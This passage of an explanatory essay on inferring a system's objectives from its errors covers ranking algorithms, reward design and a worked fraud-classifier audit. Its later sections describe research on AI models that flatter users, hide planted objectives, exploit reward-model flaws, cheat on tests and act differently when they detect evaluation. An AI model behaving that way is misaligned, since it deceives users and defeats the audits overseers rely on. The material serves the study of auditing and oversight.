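But user approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for it. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, so OpenAI released it. The company gave users' reactions more weight than its testers' unease. This is some evidence of its priorities, but weaker evidence than it may seem, because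 nobody had presented the decision as a choice between flattery and honesty.

A company has an interest in describing an unpopular product as an accident. This account is more credible than most because it includes embarrassing details, such as the decision to overrule the testers. The quick withdrawal is weaker evidence of an accident, since a company that wanted to flatter users as much as they would tolerate would also have withdrawn an update that went too far.

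### What Twitter showed and what users wanted

Many social media platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, such as whether a user will click, share or linger on them. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether this ranking gave users what they said they wanted.

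In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets together and asked about every tweet, including whether the user wanted to see others like it. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations:

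| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the user | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, but they liked the political tweets it chose less than the most recent political tweets. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. The errors are therefore consistent with an effective objective that rewards engagement even when engagement conflicts with what users say they want.

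A company could use such a ranking for at least three reasons. It may want to sell more advertising. It may believe that people's behaviour shows what they value better than their survey answers do. Or it may want to follow users' stated wishes but have too little information about them. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe such wishes. An outsider could learn more about the company's reasons by watching what it did once it had plenty of survey answers.

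Even a company that refuses to use those answers could have a respectable motive. When the researchers re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference, anger and partisanship fell, but most of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. The company might keep the engagement ranking to avoid shielding people from opposing views.

The study compared the two sets at a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm may have influenced whom they followed, and therefore the most recent tweets as well.

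### Does Amazon favour its own products?

Amazon sells its own brands on its marketplace, so it could profit from ranking them too high. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued it in September 2023, alleging, among other things, that it ranked them this way. But as *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) points out, a platform may recommend its own products more often because they are better, so the test is whether it recommends them more than their qualities deserve. The paper's tests on three of Amazon's national marketplaces found almost no evidence of favouritism.

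Other researchers have found a clear advantage for Amazon's own brands. *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) examined 3,019 searches by 184 shoppers. Amazon's brands appeared about 6 places higher than other products in the same search. After adjusting for price, ratings, delivery and other visible features, the advantage was about 4 places, compared with 6.5 for products whose sellers had paid for placement. The researchers had no data on how often people clicked on or bought each product, and they acknowledge that such data might justify the ranking.

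A researcher with sales data could apply a version of the outcome test. If Amazon's products get better places than they deserve, they should sell worse than other products in the same places. Infra-marginality is less of a problem for this comparison than for the one for police searches, because products in the same place have all received the same treatment. However, platforms rarely share sales figures.

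A further difficulty is defining what a product deserves. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) call a ranking biased if no weighting of benefits to consumers and to sellers would make it the best available. Suppose a platform can choose among three rankings:

| Ranking | Benefit to consumers | Benefit to sellers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 5 |

Ranking A is best if consumers have more than four sevenths of the weight, and B is best if they have less. Ranking C is never best, because B is better for both groups. A platform that chose C may have been promoting its own brand, but it may also have misjudged what people would buy.

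In *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, Waldfogel (2024) looked for a change over time instead. In September 2023 the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", which gave it until March 2024 to comply with a ban on favouring its own products. Waldfogel ran 100 common searches every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites and collected over 8 million results. Until the end of October, Amazon's brands ranked about 30 places higher than their visible features predicted. The advantage then dropped abruptly to about 20 places, while other common brands' positions stayed roughly constant.

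If the products' hidden appeal changes only slowly, a sudden drop in their rankings must come from a change in how Amazon treats them. In March 2024 Amazon said its rankings were unbiased. Waldfogel argues that if this was true, the more favourable rankings before the designation must have been biased.

The drop has other possible explanations. Amazon may have ranked its brands fairly at first and then demoted them to satisfy regulators, in which case the March statement was wrong. The range of products may also have changed. Any given Amazon product fell by only about 2 places, and most of the overall change came from which Amazon products appeared in the results. If Amazon had stopped selling some of its most popular items that autumn, its average position could have worsened without any change to the ranking. The drop also occurred outside the European Union, so the designation may not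 have been the only cause. The FTC's lawsuit came in the same month.

Amazon's brands may also deserve much of their prominence. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) ran a field experiment that used a browser extension to hide the brands from some shoppers. Using a model of shoppers' choices, they estimated that moving the brands down the results would leave consumers slightly worse off, because some people particularly like them. The participants were frequent Amazon customers who shopped on a computer, and the estimates cover only short-run effects. One of the researchers took a job at Amazon just after they submitted the paper, which discloses this. The result is evidence against harm to shoppers, but it doesn't settle what Amazon intended, because a company can promote its own products for profit and still happen to serve its customers.

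### Treating a written reward as evidence

Sometimes an outsider can read the objective that the operator wrote down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that even a written reward is only evidence of what its designer wanted, because designers choose a reward that works well in the situations they think of and may never have considered others.

The method assumes that the designer makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, like the softmax agent in inverse reinforcement learning:

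P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward from the behaviour it produces)

The expectation covers only the environment the designer had in mind, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards.

Suppose the carpet robot's designer can write one of two rewards. One sends the robot around the carpet at a total penalty of 6, and the other sends it across at a penalty of 4 + k. The designer writes the first. If the true k is 1, 3 or 5 with equal prior probability, and β is 1, the results are:

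| True carpet penalty | Chance of writing the first reward | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 3 | 73% | 37% |
| 5 | 95% | 49% |

A single trip around the carpet would have given the same probabilities. The exact number in the written reward doesn't matter, because penalties of 3 and 300 produce the same behaviour in the designer's building and so are equally good evidence of the true penalty.

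Suppose the robot moves to a building with a flooded corridor. The written reward has no penalty for water, so a robot that takes it literally can drive through. But the designer wrote the reward for a building with no water, where any penalty for water would have produced the same behaviour. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that the designer thought water was harmless.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated world with dirt, grass and a target, adding lava only after they had written the reward. A robot that inferred a range of possible rewards and planned for the worst of them avoided the lava better than one that took the written reward literally. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each patch of ground into a familiar type. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot had to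 infer the possible rewards from behaviour planned on the sorted terrain, which made it harder to work out how uncertain those rewards were. A robot this cautious would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good.

The same reasoning gives a charitable interpretation of the health score. A developer who considered only overall accuracy could have chosen cost as the target whether they wanted to find sick patients or expensive ones. The available options matter too, because the rewards a designer can write may not include the true one (*Active Inverse Reward Design*, 2018). Cost is easy to measure from insurance claims, but no single number captures health. Choosing cost from a short list of convenient targets reveals less about what the developer wanted than choosing it from a list that included a good measure of need.

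This interpretation becomes harder to defend once someone reports the problem to the developer. If the developer then kept the cost target, knowing about the sicker Black patients, that would be much stronger evidence that it accepts the result.

The method has limits as a guide to real companies. Its model of the designer's mistakes is simple, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out systematic ones, such as never checking how a system treats a particular group. They also chose the written rewards themselves or drew them at random, so the experiment didn't test how people write rewards. And they assume that the designer is trying to express a real aim, which may not be true of a company that writes its objective to impress a regulator.

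More evidence from the designer can narrow the possibilities. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the method looks for a single intention that would explain them all. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) has the system propose new environments to the designer. For the carpet robot, one such environment might include a flooded corridor.

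### Intention or accident?

**Errors that favour the operator** are weak evidence of intent on their own, though they are the most obvious reason for suspicion. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a company has deliberately biased its system. A deliberate bias would produce errors in the company's favour 90 percent of the time, and an accident would do so 50 percent of the time. Finding such errors raises the probability of intent to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.40), or 31 percent. But companies probably notice errors that cost them money sooner than errors that earn it. If, as a result, 80 percent of uncorrected accidents favour the company, the probability of intent is only 22 percent.

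An error is more informative if it persists after being reported, because the operator can no longer claim not to know about it. The health score's developer began working on a remedy, and OpenAI withdrew its update within days. If either had left the problem alone for years, the case that it intended the error would be stronger. Still, an operator may keep a known error because it disputes the finding, has no better target, or expects the remedy to cause worse errors elsewhere. A prompt correction, in turn, may show only that the operator feared bad publicity.

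If a system's behaviour changes after its operator's incentives change, that suggests the operator can control the behaviour and has a reason to. The strength of Waldfogel's evidence on Amazon is that it shows such a change. The evidence would be stronger if the advantage had fallen only where the new rules applied, or if it returned when regulators lost interest. An honest company may also change a fair system when the law changes, either to be safe or because the law defines fairness differently.

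Internal documents can show what people knew and which alternatives they rejected. The FTC alleges that Amazon ranked its own products above ones that it "knows are of better quality", and a ranking alone can't prove what a company knows. But an email may express only one employee's opinion, and a memo that describes a flaw doesn't show that anyone wanted it. Outsiders without legal powers often can't obtain such records, so they may have only what the operator chose to publish.

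## What can an auditor establish with these methods?

An auditor can sometimes show that a system's decisions contradict its operator's account of how it weighs different kinds of mistakes. Confirming that account is harder, because decisions that fit it usually fit other weightings too. If the system can tell when it is being tested, even a perfect match shows only how it behaves during tests.

### Auditing a fraud classifier

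Suppose a benefits agency uses a program to flag claims for investigation. The agency says that investigating an honest claimant is three times as bad as missing a fraud. That makes c, the rescaled cost of a false positive, 0.75, so the program should flag a claim only if the probability of fraud is at least 75 percent.

The auditor should write down the rival objectives before looking at any decisions, because someone who picks the loss function afterwards can make almost any pattern of errors fit. Under one objective, a missed fraud and a false alarm are equally bad, which puts the threshold at 50 percent. Under another, a missed fraud is three times as bad, which puts it at 25 percent. The list should also include explanations that don't depend on how bad each mistake is, such as the program overestimating fraud among self-employed people.

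All three ratios lead to the same decision on a claim with a 5 or 99 percent chance of fraud. The auditor therefore looks for claims near 40 and 60 percent, where the decisions differ, and adds some near 80 percent as a check.

To find those claims, the auditor needs probabilities from a source other than the program. If the program's developers gave fraud three times the normal weight in training, a claim with a true probability of 50 percent gets a score of 75 percent. A program that flags every score above 75 percent would then seem to follow the agency's ratio while treating the two mistakes as equally bad. The auditor also needs outcomes for unflagged claims, which an agency that investigates only flagged claims doesn't have. Someone has to investigate a random sample of all claims, whether or not the program flagged them. The auditor can then estimate the probability of fraud from details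 that the program also receives.

Suppose the auditor collects 200 claims at each level:

| Independent probability of fraud | Flags expected if a wrongful investigation is three times as bad | Flags expected if both are equally bad | Flags expected if a missed fraud is three times as bad | Actual flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 200 | 20 |
| 60% | 0 | 200 | 200 | 170 |
| 80% | 200 | 200 | 200 | 196 |

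The switch lies between 40 and 60 percent, so the program behaves as if a missed fraud were between 0.67 and 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful investigation. The independent probabilities are also uncertain. If 120 of the 200 claims in the middle group are fraudulent, the 95 percent interval for that group runs from 53 to 67 percent, and the interval for the group at 40 percent runs from 33 to 47 percent. Including this uncertainty widens the range of the ratio to between 0.5 and 2, which still excludes the agency's figure of one third.

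The program may also use details that the auditor's estimate leaves out, so a claim that the auditor considers 60 percent likely to be fraudulent could be 90 percent likely given everything the program receives. The auditor can check this against the outcomes. If the program applied a 75 percent threshold to accurate probabilities, at least 75 percent of the claims it flagged in each group would be fraudulent, on average. If only 110 of the 170 flagged claims in the middle group are fraudulent, the rate is 65 percent, with an interval from 58 to 72, which extra information can't explain.

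Inaccurate probabilities could still explain the wrongful flags. If most of these flags concern self-employed people with irregular incomes, the auditor can rerun their claims with tax records that confirm the income. Flags that disappear came from missing information. The auditor can also vary the stakes by changing the amount claimed, after checking that the amount isn't a sign of fraud. If the program flags large claims at a 35 percent probability of fraud and small ones at 60 percent, no single ratio describes how it weighs wrongful flags against missed fraud. A threshold that doesn't change is less informative, because a program with one fixed cutoff can't respond to the stakes.

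Finally, the auditor predicts the program's decisions on another month's claims before seeing them. The estimated threshold implies that the program will flag most claims near 60 percent, while the agency's ratio implies that it will flag almost none of them. If the estimate predicts these decisions poorly, it described the first batch of claims rather than a stable objective.

### Contradicting a statement and failing to confirm it

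The same audit could have turned out in other ways:

| Finding | What it means for the agency's ratio |
|---|---|
| Clearly fewer than 75% of all flagged claims are fraudulent | Contradicts it, if the program's probabilities are accurate |
| The switch comes at 75% for one group of claimants and 50% for another | Contradicts it as a single ratio for everyone |
| 85% of flagged claims are fraudulent | Doesn't confirm it, because a 50% threshold can produce the same average |
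| The program flags every claim above 90% and none below 30%, and there are no claims in between | Doesn't confirm it, because a missed fraud could count anywhere from 0.11 to 2.3 times as much as a wrongful investigation |
| Wrongful flags outnumber missed frauds | Says almost nothing without the probabilities |
| The switch comes between 70% and 80% | Supports it for claims like those tested |

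The test in the first row takes the least work, since it needs outcomes only for flagged claims, which the agency already investigates. An auditor can also use it to catch a false statement without estimating individual probabilities.

A program can contradict what the agency said about it even if the agency was sincere. The agency may have set the cutoff at 75 percent without knowing that training had inflated the scores. The training code would show the inflation, and correcting the scores would fix the problem. How the agency responds after hearing about it is better evidence of what the agency wants.

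### Searching for an objective nobody has stated

Many audits of language models start without a stated ratio or a list of rival objectives. Researchers practise on models in which a colleague has planted an objective, so that their answers can be checked. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to keep quiet about it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first three teams found the objective and the fourth did not.

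The successful teams combined several kinds of evidence, including features that a sparse autoencoder found in the model's internal activity, searches of the training data, and prompts that made the model continue a conversation in the user's role. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that an AI agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools solved the same exercise in 13 percent of runs. The agent tended to fixate on early guesses, and pooling the findings of many runs raised the rate to 42 percent. Searching the training data and looking inside the model were key to success. The researchers had used this exercise to develop the agent, so the rates may overstate the agent's ability.

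AuditBench extends the idea to 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Its investigating agent could make ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered about as much. Averaged across tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3 percent for the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent for the hardest.

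Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis was easier than thinking of the right one. One agent, auditing a model that cheated on programming tests, saw internal features related to competitive programming but still asked generic questions about puzzles. The fraud audit avoids this difficulty because the hypothesis comes from the agency's statement, but the auditor could miss an objective that nobody put on the list.

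Counting only successes also hides false alarms. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditing program read answers from a model with no planted behaviour. With two of the prompts, it correctly concluded that there was none only about half the time. With a prompt that forbade the model to deny having goals, it rarely did. Its main mistake was to report a vague, benign-sounding goal that would fit most models. Anyone running a real audit therefore needs to know its false-alarm rate. In a blind exercise, Anthropic included two ordinary models alongside three trained to sabotage its work, which lets auditors count false alarms as well as misses.

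### What internal access adds to a record of decisions

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is the planted-objective exercise closest to the fraud audit. It trained 720 small models to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, according to hidden rules. Each case had ten attributes, and the rule used one to four of them. An auditing program saw ten random decisions and had to predict the other 90.

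For models that had not learned to explain themselves, the record of decisions alone gave these results:

| Attributes in the rule | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% |
| 2 | 83.9% |
| 3 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 57.2% |

Always guessing a rule's more common answer would have been right up to 60 percent of the time, so with four attributes the auditor had learned very little. Tools that traced how strongly each attribute influenced the output raised average accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The other internal tools, including sparse autoencoders, added almost nothing. Zhong and colleagues think this is because those tools mostly detected which attributes were present, not which ones affected the decision.

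Asking the model for its reasons worked best when it had learned to explain itself truthfully, and 81.8 percent of predictions were then correct. When it had learned to give false reasons, asking was slightly worse than not asking (73.1 percent correct versus 75.0 percent).

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can contribute. Let I be the information that the tool's output provides about a new decision, beyond the observed decisions and the model's explanation. Then

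gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is in nats, a unit in which a fair coin toss carries about 0.69. A tool that adds 0.005 nats can improve accuracy by at most 5 points. The formula implies that internal access helps most when few decisions have been recorded. Consistent with this, the best tool's advantage in the experiment was about 10 points when auditors saw three decisions instead of ten. *Pando*'s auditors also couldn't choose their cases, and an auditor who can run the model on chosen cases has less need for internal tools.

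Internal tools that reveal planted behaviours may not reveal behaviours that arise naturally. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models using seven training methods. Although the models showed each habit about equally often, internal tools revealed it easily in some and barely at all in others. The habits were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into the model's normal training, which is closer to how an unwanted objective would arise in practice.

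Audit results for medical models are similarly uneven. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) audited 163 models with planted biases, including one towards lower doses for Asian patients. The auditing agent started with ten biased answers from each model. It found racial bias most easily and age bias least easily. All three tools for examining a model's internals helped it find racial bias, but one made it less successful at finding age bias. Questioning alone worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, so a model that reasons silently would be harder to audit by questioning.

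An auditor of the fraud program would benefit most from access to the training code, which contains the weight on fraud; the scores, which show how far that weight distorted them; and a private copy, on which the auditor could run thousands of borderline claims. None of this requires interpreting the network's internal activity.

### Systems that respond to being tested

All these audits assume that a system behaves in use as it does under test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that behavioural tests can't identify a system's objective if that assumption fails. The theorem rests on three conditions:

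1. The evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions.
2. The system can make its behaviour depend on signals that tend to accompany testing.
3. At least two possible objectives lead to the same behaviour in every tested interaction and to different behaviour elsewhere.

In these conditions, each possible test result has the same probability under both objectives, so no result can be evidence for one over the other. The objectives are again observationally equivalent, but for a different reason.

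The theorem's conclusion rests almost entirely on the third condition, which assumes that two indistinguishable objectives exist, the very thing in question. The proof would also work for a system that never recognized a test but failed on a rare kind of claim that nobody tried. The second condition explains why the problem might persist however many tests an evaluator runs. The theorem therefore leaves open the important question of whether real systems have such objectives.

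In one of Santos-Grueiro's two examples, a simulated agent must cross a grid with patches of lava. Every test layout has blue guardrails, but only half the layouts in normal use do. One agent always avoids the lava. Another avoids it when there are guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test runs, both fail about 0.01 percent of the time. In normal use, the first fails 0.024 percent of the time and the second 48 percent.

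This evaluator was easy to fool. Ten runs drawn from normal use would have had a 99.9 percent chance of exposing the second agent. Removing the guardrails from a test layout would also have worked, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. But the first test requires access to ordinary cases, and the second requires the evaluator to suspect that the guardrails matter.

The second example is Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model trained to output one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told it was in normal use. It did this perfectly on new questions. When those statements were reworded, it gave the intended label in only 15.9 percent of cases and neither label in about two thirds. The model had learned to react to particular phrases more than to the idea of being tested.

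One objection to the argument is that training favours simple behaviour, and a system that behaves the same everywhere is simpler than one with a hidden switch. Santos-Grueiro replies that about 1,500 examples and standard training were enough to create a switch. This shows that training can produce a switch when the examples are designed to create one, but not how often it does so with other examples.

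Another reply is to make tests harder to recognize. Santos-Grueiro derives a bound that supports this. If I is now the information, in nats, that a system's inputs carry about whether it is under test, and tests and normal use are equally common, then

difference in the probability of any action ≤ √(2I)

If the inputs allow a system to guess correctly 60 percent of the time, I is about 0.02 and the difference is at most 20 percentage points. At 51 percent, it is at most 2 points, which could still matter if the action is disastrous. An auditor can get close to this by drawing test cases from real use and submitting them through the same channel. That is fairly easy for a fraud program that receives a fixed list of details about each claim. It is much harder for a language model, whose inputs may include long instructions, files and simulated tools.

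Language models distinguish tests from ordinary conversations to some extent. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of any of six open models to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers gave no sign that the model recognized a test. The classifier may have partly relied on differences in style between exam questions and chat, and the study didn't measure whether recognizing a test made the models behave better. The results still show that an auditor can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognized a test.

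The evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites others in which recognition had little effect, and notes that recognizing a test is different from acting on it. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

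Santos-Grueiro's own remedy is to look inside the system, since two objectives that produce the same answers may do so through different computations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently under test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. However, the researchers already knew what behaviour they had planted. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools can give guarantees, and results on planted behaviours have been uneven, which is a good reason for caution.

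If the fraud program wrongly flags claims during a test in a way that contradicts the agency's ratio, that finding holds for the tested cases, because the program did make those decisions. The argument instead weakens a finding of agreement, since a program that matches the ratio during the test may not match it elsewhere.

### Who can get the data

An audit based on errors needs the system's decisions on borderline cases, outcomes that don't depend on those decisions, and preferably the right to submit new cases. As of December 2026, the law gives different people different parts of this.

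Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. This could help them examine how a social network ranks posts, but it doesn't cover benefits agencies. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, or independent experts it appoints, evaluate general-purpose models with access that can include source code. Researchers can't invoke that power. In the United States, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

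The US federal arrangement is voluntary. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories of a White House accord of September 29, 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as self-regulation built around independent audits and internal controls. On December 3 the companies and the administration agreed that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, though Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding. Control standards and board reviews are scheduled for January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

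A company could give an auditor it hires weights and training data that no outside researcher can demand. Whether the auditor can then infer an objective depends on the terms of the audit, especially whether the auditor may choose the test cases and publish findings the company dislikes. Some of the necessary data may not exist. If the benefits agency has never investigated a random sample of unflagged claims, an auditor with full access to its files still can't tell how many frauds the program missed.
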